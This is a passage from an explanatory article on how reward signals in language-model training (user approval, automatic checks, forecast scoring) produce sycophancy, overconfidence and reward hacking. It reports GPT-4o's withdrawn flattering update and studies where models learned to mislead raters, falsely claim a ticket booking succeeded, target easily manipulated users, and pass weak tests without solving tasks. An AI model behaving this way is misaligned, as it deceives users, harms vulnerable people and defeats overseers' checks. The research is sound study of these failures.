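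A developer who follows the average will add tables for everyone. The researchers simulated voters with these varied tastes and let each choose one of ten models to use for everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, but a different model was the best choice for 53% of the voters. A service that chose among the ten models' answers knowing both the request and the user's tastes would beat Gemini's answer 65% of the time, compared with 54% if it knew only the request. The models chosen using both also scored lower on standard tests, averaging 63 points to Gemini's 70.

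These are predictions from past votes, not results from real users. The data also didn't track individuals, so some of the apparent differences between people may be the same person wanting different things on different days. But if tastes are fairly stable, a service could learn them from the kind of vote Arena collects. In the simulation, 40 votes from one person closed 58% of the gap between knowing only the request and also knowing that person's tastes.

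## Training on approval: GPT-4o and experiments with human raters

An arena mostly ranks models that already exist, but developers can also train on what users click. In April 2025 OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days. It was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear rather than what was true or good for them. OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out almost at once and said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025, described the training and testing in more detail.

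### What changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models partly by reinforcement learning with several rewards. The rewards are based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes to the model's memory of past conversations and some newer data.

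OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked good on their own, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company hasn't published the weight it gave each signal, but a made-up example shows how a small change in weighting might be enough. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.66 to 0.58. With 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.62, and training starts to favor flattery.

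Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI was concerned about the effect on mental health, since many of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users had begun asking it for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use had shown that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

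### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Such tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably do well on a count of thumbs-ups, so the A/B test was prone to miss much the same problems as the new reward.

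The only warning came from the expert testers who talk to each model before launch. Some of them said that GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

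OpenAI then changed its release process. It said problems such as deception, hallucination (stating made-up facts) and an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and offer an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback. It also planned to base training more on long-term satisfaction.

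This explanation is plausible, but it is the company's early assessment of its own mistake. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI hasn't published measurements of their separate effects. It said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Experiments that change one reward at a time give better evidence about the cause.

### Raters who run out of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on approval and then measured approval and correctness separately. In their reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own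 tests.

The researchers knew the right answers because readers without a time limit had determined the answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests. The 35 raters for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten for the programming task were students who knew Python. All of them earned more for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues trained two models for the reading task, one with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They didn't have enough human judgements to do the same for programming. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

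| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models became more convincing, but the share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, so these raters would have done better to ignore the model's argument.

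The original models' errors were often easy to spot, for example when an argument started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first. In one case, a rater quickly spotted the fault in the original model's program, which passed 58.1% of the full tests. The trained model's program passed only 32.6% of them, but it passed all three tests that the rater wrote.

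The raters put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They spent slightly longer on its programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and used the full three minutes on both sets of reading answers. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also used the same method to train models on the true answers. Correctness improved, while approval rose only a little or fell, and the models misled raters far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

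Raters had three minutes with a passage that most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read. The results therefore apply best to raters who can't properly check an answer, which probably includes many arena voters. More time might help, but it may not fully solve the problem, because the first reading model caused the largest rise in raters' errors even though the judgements behind it came from people with no time limit. Careful judgements may lose some of their value when a reward model is trained to imitate them.

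The programming result also differs slightly from the other two because its reward came from a program that ran two tests. This was an incomplete outcome signal that imitated hurried raters. The study covers only two tasks and models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### Targeting the users who are easiest to please

Unlike most hired raters, a user who clicks thumbs-up has often just told the model a good deal about themselves, so the model can learn to treat different users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by repeatedly training a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

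In one setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket but received an error that the user couldn't see. Since users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had already had safety training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour.

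Not everyone would reward harmful advice, so the researchers ran a version of the first setting in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

To see why, imagine 100 users, of whom two give a thumbs-up only to harmful encouragement and 98 only to good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice earns 98 thumbs-ups, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement earns two. A model that can tell the groups apart can earn all 100. Its average behaviour barely changes, so a developer who looks only at averages may not notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the model trained on a mix of users like this. Even models trained only on users who could be manipulated often scored no worse than before training.

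Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and the descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Targeting still emerged without an explicit statement that these users were gullible, but real conversations may contain weaker clues. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often this happens in real products.

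### When the reward is persuasion

Approval differs from persuasion, since a user can approve of an answer without changing their mind. But a reward for changing people's minds, like a reward for approval, depends on how an answer affects them, whether or not it is true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), provides evidence on this from 76,977 British adults. Each talked to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position on a political issue. They rated their agreement with that position before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

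The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. With two Llama models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but had no significant effect on persuasion.

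The difference between two versions of GPT-4o was much larger. The March 2025 version shifted opinions by 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The March version came out about a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew. The researchers couldn't see how OpenAI had trained either version, so nobody outside the company can tell whether user feedback contributed to the difference.

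The more persuasive models generally made more factual claims. When the researchers told models to use facts and evidence, the average shift in opinion rose from 8.34 points to 10.60. Under this instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (roughly six or seven) were inaccurate. Across the whole study, they averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0% (roughly one) were inaccurate.

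The persuasion doesn't seem to have depended on false claims. Telling the largest Llama model to invent information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy was therefore probably a side effect of making so many claims. If so, a developer might be able to penalise false claims without making the model much less convincing.

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Participants were paid, though, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Outside an experiment, many people would stop sooner. Choosing among 12 replies also selects for persuasion less strongly than training the model itself, so direct training could have larger effects.

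### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts for an audience of 20 characters simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The audience chose between two texts at a time, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Another AI model then checked the texts for false or harmful content. The table shows the share of texts with each problem before and after training with the second method.

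| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% to 1.27% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Populism in election statements | 26.69% to 29.87% | 23.02% to 24.97% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.70% to 7.23% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% to 4.79% | 7.78% to 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.60% to 1.86% | 0.98% to 1.37% |

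El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. One post counted as disinformation gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the news article said at least 78. Llama's rate on social media fell. Some of the other changes are too small to mean much. Llama made about three more misleading sales pitches out of 1,024, and the original model's rate varied by more than this when the researchers repeated the check.

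With a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and similar facts, populism and misrepresentation again rose on average, by about 19% and 18% of their original rates. Disinformation in election statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So it seems fairly safe to say that competing for an audience can make models more populist and more likely to exaggerate, but the evidence that it makes them spread disinformation is weaker.

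The training used simulated customers, but it also worked on real people, who chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). However, nobody has repeated the training with human customers, who might know more about the products and reject false claims.

### How much people like flattery

The most obvious reason training on approval might produce sycophancy is that people rate sycophantic answers higher. Several studies have tested this directly, and the preference is more complicated than it appeared in the GPT-4o episode.

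People seem to like being told they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, both in hypothetical situations and in live conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6%, compared with about a third if people had no preference. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

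This distinction matters for training because a thumbs-up doesn't show why the user gave it. A user may give one because they felt understood, and the developer may count it as evidence of good advice.

But more flattery doesn't always lead to more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants used an ordinary assistant, an "objective" one and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. They rated the objective assistant worst, giving it an average of 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary assistant. They didn't rate either sycophantic assistant significantly higher than the ordinary one. Perhaps ordinary assistants are already as agreeable as most people want, or perhaps the participants disliked the objective one more for its manner than for its disagreement.

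People also react differently to different kinds of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less when they found it obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and more when they found it excited (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. If this holds more generally, user ratings may discourage grovelling but do little to discourage a chatbot from agreeing with a bad plan.

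The votes that developers train on show a mild version of the same preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines Chatbot Arena votes and two other sets of human comparisons. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Human votes therefore don't consistently favor flattery. Training on them may still do harm in particular situations, because it amplifies even slight preferences.

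### A more bullish assistant

A model can pick up habits other than agreeing with the user when a developer turns it into an assistant. In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (2025, revised July 2026), Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray studied replies to posts on r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum where private investors discuss shares. They had Mistral 7B, a small model, reply to 28,922 posts that argued for or against buying a share. For 15,206 of these posts, they could compare the model's replies with replies people had written.

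The researchers measured how bullish a conversation was by having a language model read it and estimate the probability that the share price would rise. The average human reply lowered this probability by 0.23, while the assistant's reply raised it by 0.03. Telling the assistant to answer as a professional investor reduced this gap by only about 14%.

They then repeated the exercise with Mistral's base model, which was trained only to continue text. For this comparison, they also used the base model to do the reading. On average, the base model's replies were 0.022 more bullish than people's, and the assistant's were 0.108 more bullish. Both versions had learned from the same original text, so the assistant's extra bullishness must have come from its later training or from the chat format in which it receives messages.

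Even when a post predicted a fall, the assistant was more bullish than human commenters, by 0.100 on the same measure. If it had simply been agreeing with investors, it would have been gloomier than the commenters on those posts. Balasubramaniam and colleagues conclude that the assistant has a bullish default, which it expresses in decisive language. It used words such as "clearly" and "definitely" three times as often as the base model.

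The study shows that turning a model into an assistant can change its advice, but not that RLHF made the assistant bullish. *Mistral 7B* (2023), which introduced the model, describes the assistant as a simple and preliminary demonstration, fine-tuned on publicly available sets of instructions. The paper doesn't describe any training on human votes. GPT-4o-mini was also more bullish than people in a smaller test, but the researchers had no base version to compare it with.

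### Keeping approval while limiting the harm

Despite these problems, developers have good reason to train on approval. A base model may not answer the question it is given. Balasubramaniam and colleagues describe an example from a 2022 paper by Ouyang et al., in which someone asks a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The base version of GPT-3 responded as if it were continuing a piece of text, while the version trained to follow instructions gave a short, suitable answer. Human demonstrations explain part of the improvement, but models also learned what a helpful answer looks like from comparisons by human raters. Bhaskar and colleagues' small Llama model also became much better at chat when they trained it against a reward model.

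Even after withdrawing its update, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users can tell when an answer ignores the question or is impossible to follow. OpenAI's account also suggests that training on approval is less dangerous when other qualities are strongly rewarded too, since the earlier mix of rewards had limited sycophancy.

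Penalizing flattery might not reduce a model's approval ratings much. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the ordinary assistant was rated as highly as the sycophantic ones, so a model can apparently be popular without flattering people more than usual. But the objective assistant's low ratings suggest that a developer who penalized every expression of warmth or agreement might get a model that people trust less, including when it is right.

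Deciding to penalise a behaviour is easier than targeting it accurately in training. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into the training on user feedback, but this wasn't very effective, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The added safety training did improve the models' scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model went from lying about successful bookings to talking users out of making them, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for a filter to catch, because the same remark could be honest advice.

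Giving raters better information looks more promising, at least where someone can find out the truth. Wen and colleagues' models misled people far less when the reward depended on the correct answer. Raters could also run more tests, consult an expert or give feedback after the consequences are known. But personal advice may have no correct answer. In GPT-4o's case, the expert testers' vague unease proved more useful than the statistics.

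Comparable measurements of sycophancy in recent models are scarce. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (July 2026) includes one comparison across models from several developers. The researchers had a language model rate conversations from 1 to 9 on how much the chatbot flattered the user and, separately, on how much it agreed with them. They found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time on either scale. Chatbots based on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 that they had instructed to be more sycophantic scored higher than any model with ordinary instructions.

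The lack of an increase is mildly reassuring, because growing competition for users could have made each generation more flattering than the last. But it doesn't mean that flattery has decreased, and an average over conversations could miss a model that flatters only a few vulnerable users. The agreement scale also measures how far a chatbot endorses the user's position, whether or not that position is correct, so a model could score high for agreeing with people who were right.

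## Training on checked answers: mathematics and code

When a program can check a model's answers, developers can train the model on the results of those checks without asking people to rate the answers. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025.

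### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a large base model without giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them. The model received rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and final answer in separately marked parts of the text, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

The training algorithm then scored each answer relative to the others in its group:

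score = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two of them are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer scores 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

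| Correct answers out of eight | Score of each correct answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no correct answers | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | no wrong answers |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when few others in its group are correct. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The reward for layout soon stops mattering for the same reason. Once every answer in a group has the right layout, they all get the same bonus, and subtracting the average removes it.

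On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, the model's success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts at each problem. The model's answers grew much longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

Automatic checking made this practical. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A person marking one answer a minute would need about 44 years of full-time work.

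This kind of training works only if the base model already solves a problem occasionally. If it has a 15.6% chance on each attempt, 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 93% of the time. If it has no chance, training has no correct answers to reinforce. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) concludes that this training sharpens abilities a model already has but doesn't add new ones. DeepSeek's base model may have had indirect help, because the web pages it learned from included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

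Newer models have long since passed R1-Zero's scores, and RLVR is now a standard way to train models that reason before they answer. Researchers also use it on small budgets and for tasks beyond mathematics. Verma used one or a few graphics processors to train models that search the web and use other tools, though a 14-billion-parameter model couldn't learn to fix bugs in whole software projects.

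### What the reward leaves out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single answer. Neither problem lowered its reward as long as the final answer was right. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, so reasoning with 900 of its 1,000 words in that language would earn 0.9. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance.

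R1-Zero was also a poor assistant. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, in which a program checks whether answers follow instructions, and won only 24.7% of its comparisons in AlpacaEval, a chat test. The finished R1, whose later training included preference rewards, scored 83.3% and 87.6% on the same tests. But R1-Zero did better than R1 on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, 88.1% to 78.8%, so the extra training also made some results worse.

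The basic reward doesn't discourage needlessly long reasoning either. A correct answer earns the same reward after 300 words of reasoning as after 30,000. DeepSeek reports that even R1 sometimes reasoned for too long about simple questions.

### Why guessing pays

If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, and guessing is still better when the chance is only 1%. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, the guess with a 30% chance averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model should say that it doesn't know.

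Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors begin when a base model learns from text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. They expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests on which developers compete count that as failure. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial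 credit.

The Nature version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. But o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, so a developer who chose between them on that measure would pick the model that gives more wrong answers.

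This argument is mainly about how developers test and select models. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that training on a 1-or-0 reward makes models overconfident. They trained a small Qwen model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs, and then asked it how confident it was in each answer. A well-calibrated model that states 70% confidence, for example, is right about 70% of the time.

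Ordinary RLVR raised the model's accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. The gap would be the same if its stated confidence were always 100%, because 37% of its answers were wrong. Its stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On six other sets of questions, RLVR barely changed accuracy but widened the gap from 40 to 46 percentage points.

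*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a study by Kirichenko et al. in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they should not answer. The average covers 20 datasets but only two pairs of models.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (2025) uses the simplest remedy, a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Suppose that, of the eight answers in the earlier example, two are correct, three are wrong and three are "I don't know". Under the 1-or-0 reward, the wrong and "I don't know" answers all score −0.58. Under the three-level reward, the correct answers score +1.44, the "I don't know" answers +0.16 and the wrong answers −1.12, so training now slightly favours admitting ignorance.

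But a model can learn to abstain too often. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only errors and "I don't know", so "I don't know" always scores highest in them. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which the model settles on declining to answer before it has found the correct answers it could have learned to give.

A fixed penalty also suits some uses better than others, because a wrong guess about a lift's capacity may be dangerous, while one about an acronym does little harm. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question. If the user wants an answer only when the model is more than t confident, a wrong answer should lose t / (1 − t) points, which is 1 point for 50% confidence, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

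Telling a model the scoring rules isn't enough by itself. Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

The researchers also tried a safeguard in which a model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. Without stated penalties, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score, even when errors carried no penalty and the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

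He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow stated confidence targets. An earlier attempt by Wu et al. had failed, which He, He and colleagues attribute partly to the group formula. If four answers are wrong and four are "I don't know", a penalty of 1 for wrong answers gives them a score of −1 and the others +1. A penalty of 9 gives the same scores, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger penalty. The scores therefore give the model little indication that the penalty has changed.

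He and colleagues subtracted the average but left out the division. This preserved the difference between penalties but let the largest ones dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled those down. As the accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the target, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy would still have got less on average.

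Damani and colleagues instead had the model give a confidence with every answer and subtracted a penalty from the usual reward. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%. The model can still give its best guess, but the scoring now rewards it for reporting its uncertainty accurately.

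With this reward, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03 on the questions used for training. Accuracy was 62.1%, close to the 63.0% from ordinary RLVR. In mathematics the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On the six unfamiliar sets of questions it was 0.21, less than half the figure for ordinary RLVR but still large enough to mislead someone who took the confidence numbers literally. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that models trained to write their confidence as text also tend to use only a few values. Its method calculates confidence from the model's output probabilities instead.

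### Passing the check without doing the task

A lucky guess at least gives the right answer, but a program written to satisfy particular tests may pass them all without solving the problem, and the group formula can reward this strongly. Suppose a problem is so hard that none of the model's eight programs solves it, but one passes because the tests are incomplete. That program scores +2.65, the highest score possible in a group of eight. Weak tests therefore do the most damage on hard problems, where there may be no correct program to reward alongside the false one.

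In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, which rewarded passing two simple tests, the test score diverged from correctness. But those tests were deliberately weak, so the result can't be used to estimate how often a large coding model games its tests in ordinary use.

More thorough tests are the obvious remedy, especially tests that differ from the ones the model can see, but they take longer to run. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering by early 2025 because each evaluation took so long, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's previous model. Developers must therefore weigh better checks against the number of attempts a model can learn from.

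Rewarding qualities other than correctness can create new ways to cheat. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploited a reward with several parts, Verma made the other parts depend on correctness. For example, if correctness earns 1 point and tidiness earns 0.5, a tidy wrong answer would normally get 0.5, but with this change it gets nothing.

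Checkers can also reject good answers. Damani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its text exactly matched the expected answer, so a model that wrote "NYC" instead of "New York City" would get no credit. A language model used as the checker can recognise that the two mean the same thing, but it may also accept a convincing bluff. Language models mark answers in four of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues examined. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for mathematics and code because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

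### Requests without an answer key

Most requests to chatbots have no answer key. The mathematics models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested scored low on chat, which suggests that skills learned from checkable problems don't transfer well to other requests.

Bhaskar and colleagues also had models reason before answering, but scored the answers with a reward model trained on human preferences, so the reward was again an approval signal. Their small Llama model scored 38.1 on the chat test WildBench, compared with 33.2 for one trained the same way without reasoning, which suggests that reasoning can help with chat. Its creative writing score was lower, however, at 80.9 compared with 84.2.

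Another approach is to have a model judge answers by written criteria for what makes an answer good. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for creative writing at the Chinese company Alibaba, in *Writing-Zero*. Their judge model reads two texts written for the same request. It starts from general principles of good writing, adds principles that suit the request, writes a critique and scores each text from 0 to 10.

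During training, the writing model produces several texts, and one is picked at random as the standard. A text earns +1 if the judge scores it above the standard and −1 otherwise. The standard rises as the model improves.

Jia and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, and a program can check which of two scores is higher. But the judge learned from recorded preferences, so being "correct" meant agreeing with somebody's taste. The researchers started with about 30,000 pairs of texts, each with a known preference, and used an ordinary reward model to select about 10,000 of them. In training, the judge received +1 for scoring the preferred text higher and −1 for scoring it lower.

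The judge can also inherit biases unrelated to taste. Jia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the first sample judgements, and it scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. They presented each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where Claude's judgement matched the recorded preference both times. This removes a bias towards the first text, but not one that the recorded preferences share, such as a liking for ornate prose.

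Written criteria still have advantages over a preference score alone. A developer can read the critique to see why a text won, and can change a principle that produces bad results. Jia and colleagues found that their model resisted reward hacking better than one trained with an ordinary reward model. Models trained the ordinary way often added long explanations of how well they had met the request, even when they hadn't. However, Jia and colleagues tracked this improvement during training with scores from a reward model, which may share some of the judge's preferences.

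Grading criteria can even bring back the incentive to guess. WildBench, the only one of the ten tests that gave partial credit for "I don't know", has a language model mark answers from 1 to 10 using written guidelines. According to Kalai and colleagues, an honest "I don't know" may score lower under these guidelines than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

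## Training on resolved forecasts

Fifteen years after Fortune ranked Apple's forecasters, one of its editors ran a similar contest between analysts and an AI system from the startup Samaya (Roberts, 2026, *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*). Samaya forecast revenue or earnings per share for 50 companies at least a day before each one reported. Its forecasts were closer to the actual figures than the analysts' consensus for 40 of them. For UPS, it forecast adjusted earnings of $1.65 a share, while the consensus was $1.62 and the actual figure was $1.67.

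This was a single quarter, and the 50 results aren't independent. If analysts tend to guess low, a forecaster could beat them repeatedly by adding a few cents to the consensus. Samaya's system must have done more than that, because it beat the analysts on Verizon's revenue by guessing lower than they did. Its losses were mostly on very large companies. Samaya's chief executive said this was because the system hadn't seen most of the private research on those companies.

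A contest like this ranks finished systems, but developers can also train models on the results. A model forecasts whether an event will happen, and its reward depends on how the forecast compares with the outcome. This is the closest that AI training comes to ranking analysts by accuracy. It differs from training on mathematics because a good forecast can still turn out wrong. For example, a 60% chance of rain may have been a perfect forecast for a day that stayed dry.

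### Scoring a probability

Meteorologists developed ways to score probabilities in the 1950s. The best known is the Brier score, which Damani and colleagues used to train models to report their confidence. It equals (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

If the true chance of the event is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

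The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is the penalty for stating something other than the true chance. When the true chance is 60%, stating 90% instead of 60% worsens the average score from 0.24 to 0.33. Because forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

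Many natural-looking scores don't have this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, then for an event with a 60% chance of happening, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so a forecaster would do best to exaggerate. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is proper and penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives an event no chance loses 1 point under the Brier score if it happens, but an infinite amount under the logarithmic score.

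Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. A perfect forecaster would average 0.24 on events with a 60% chance and 0.09 on events with a 90% chance, so a worse score may only mean that the questions were harder.

### How contests reward exaggeration

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts if forecasters care only about getting the best expected score. Most contests give prizes only to the top-ranked forecasters, which changes the best strategy.

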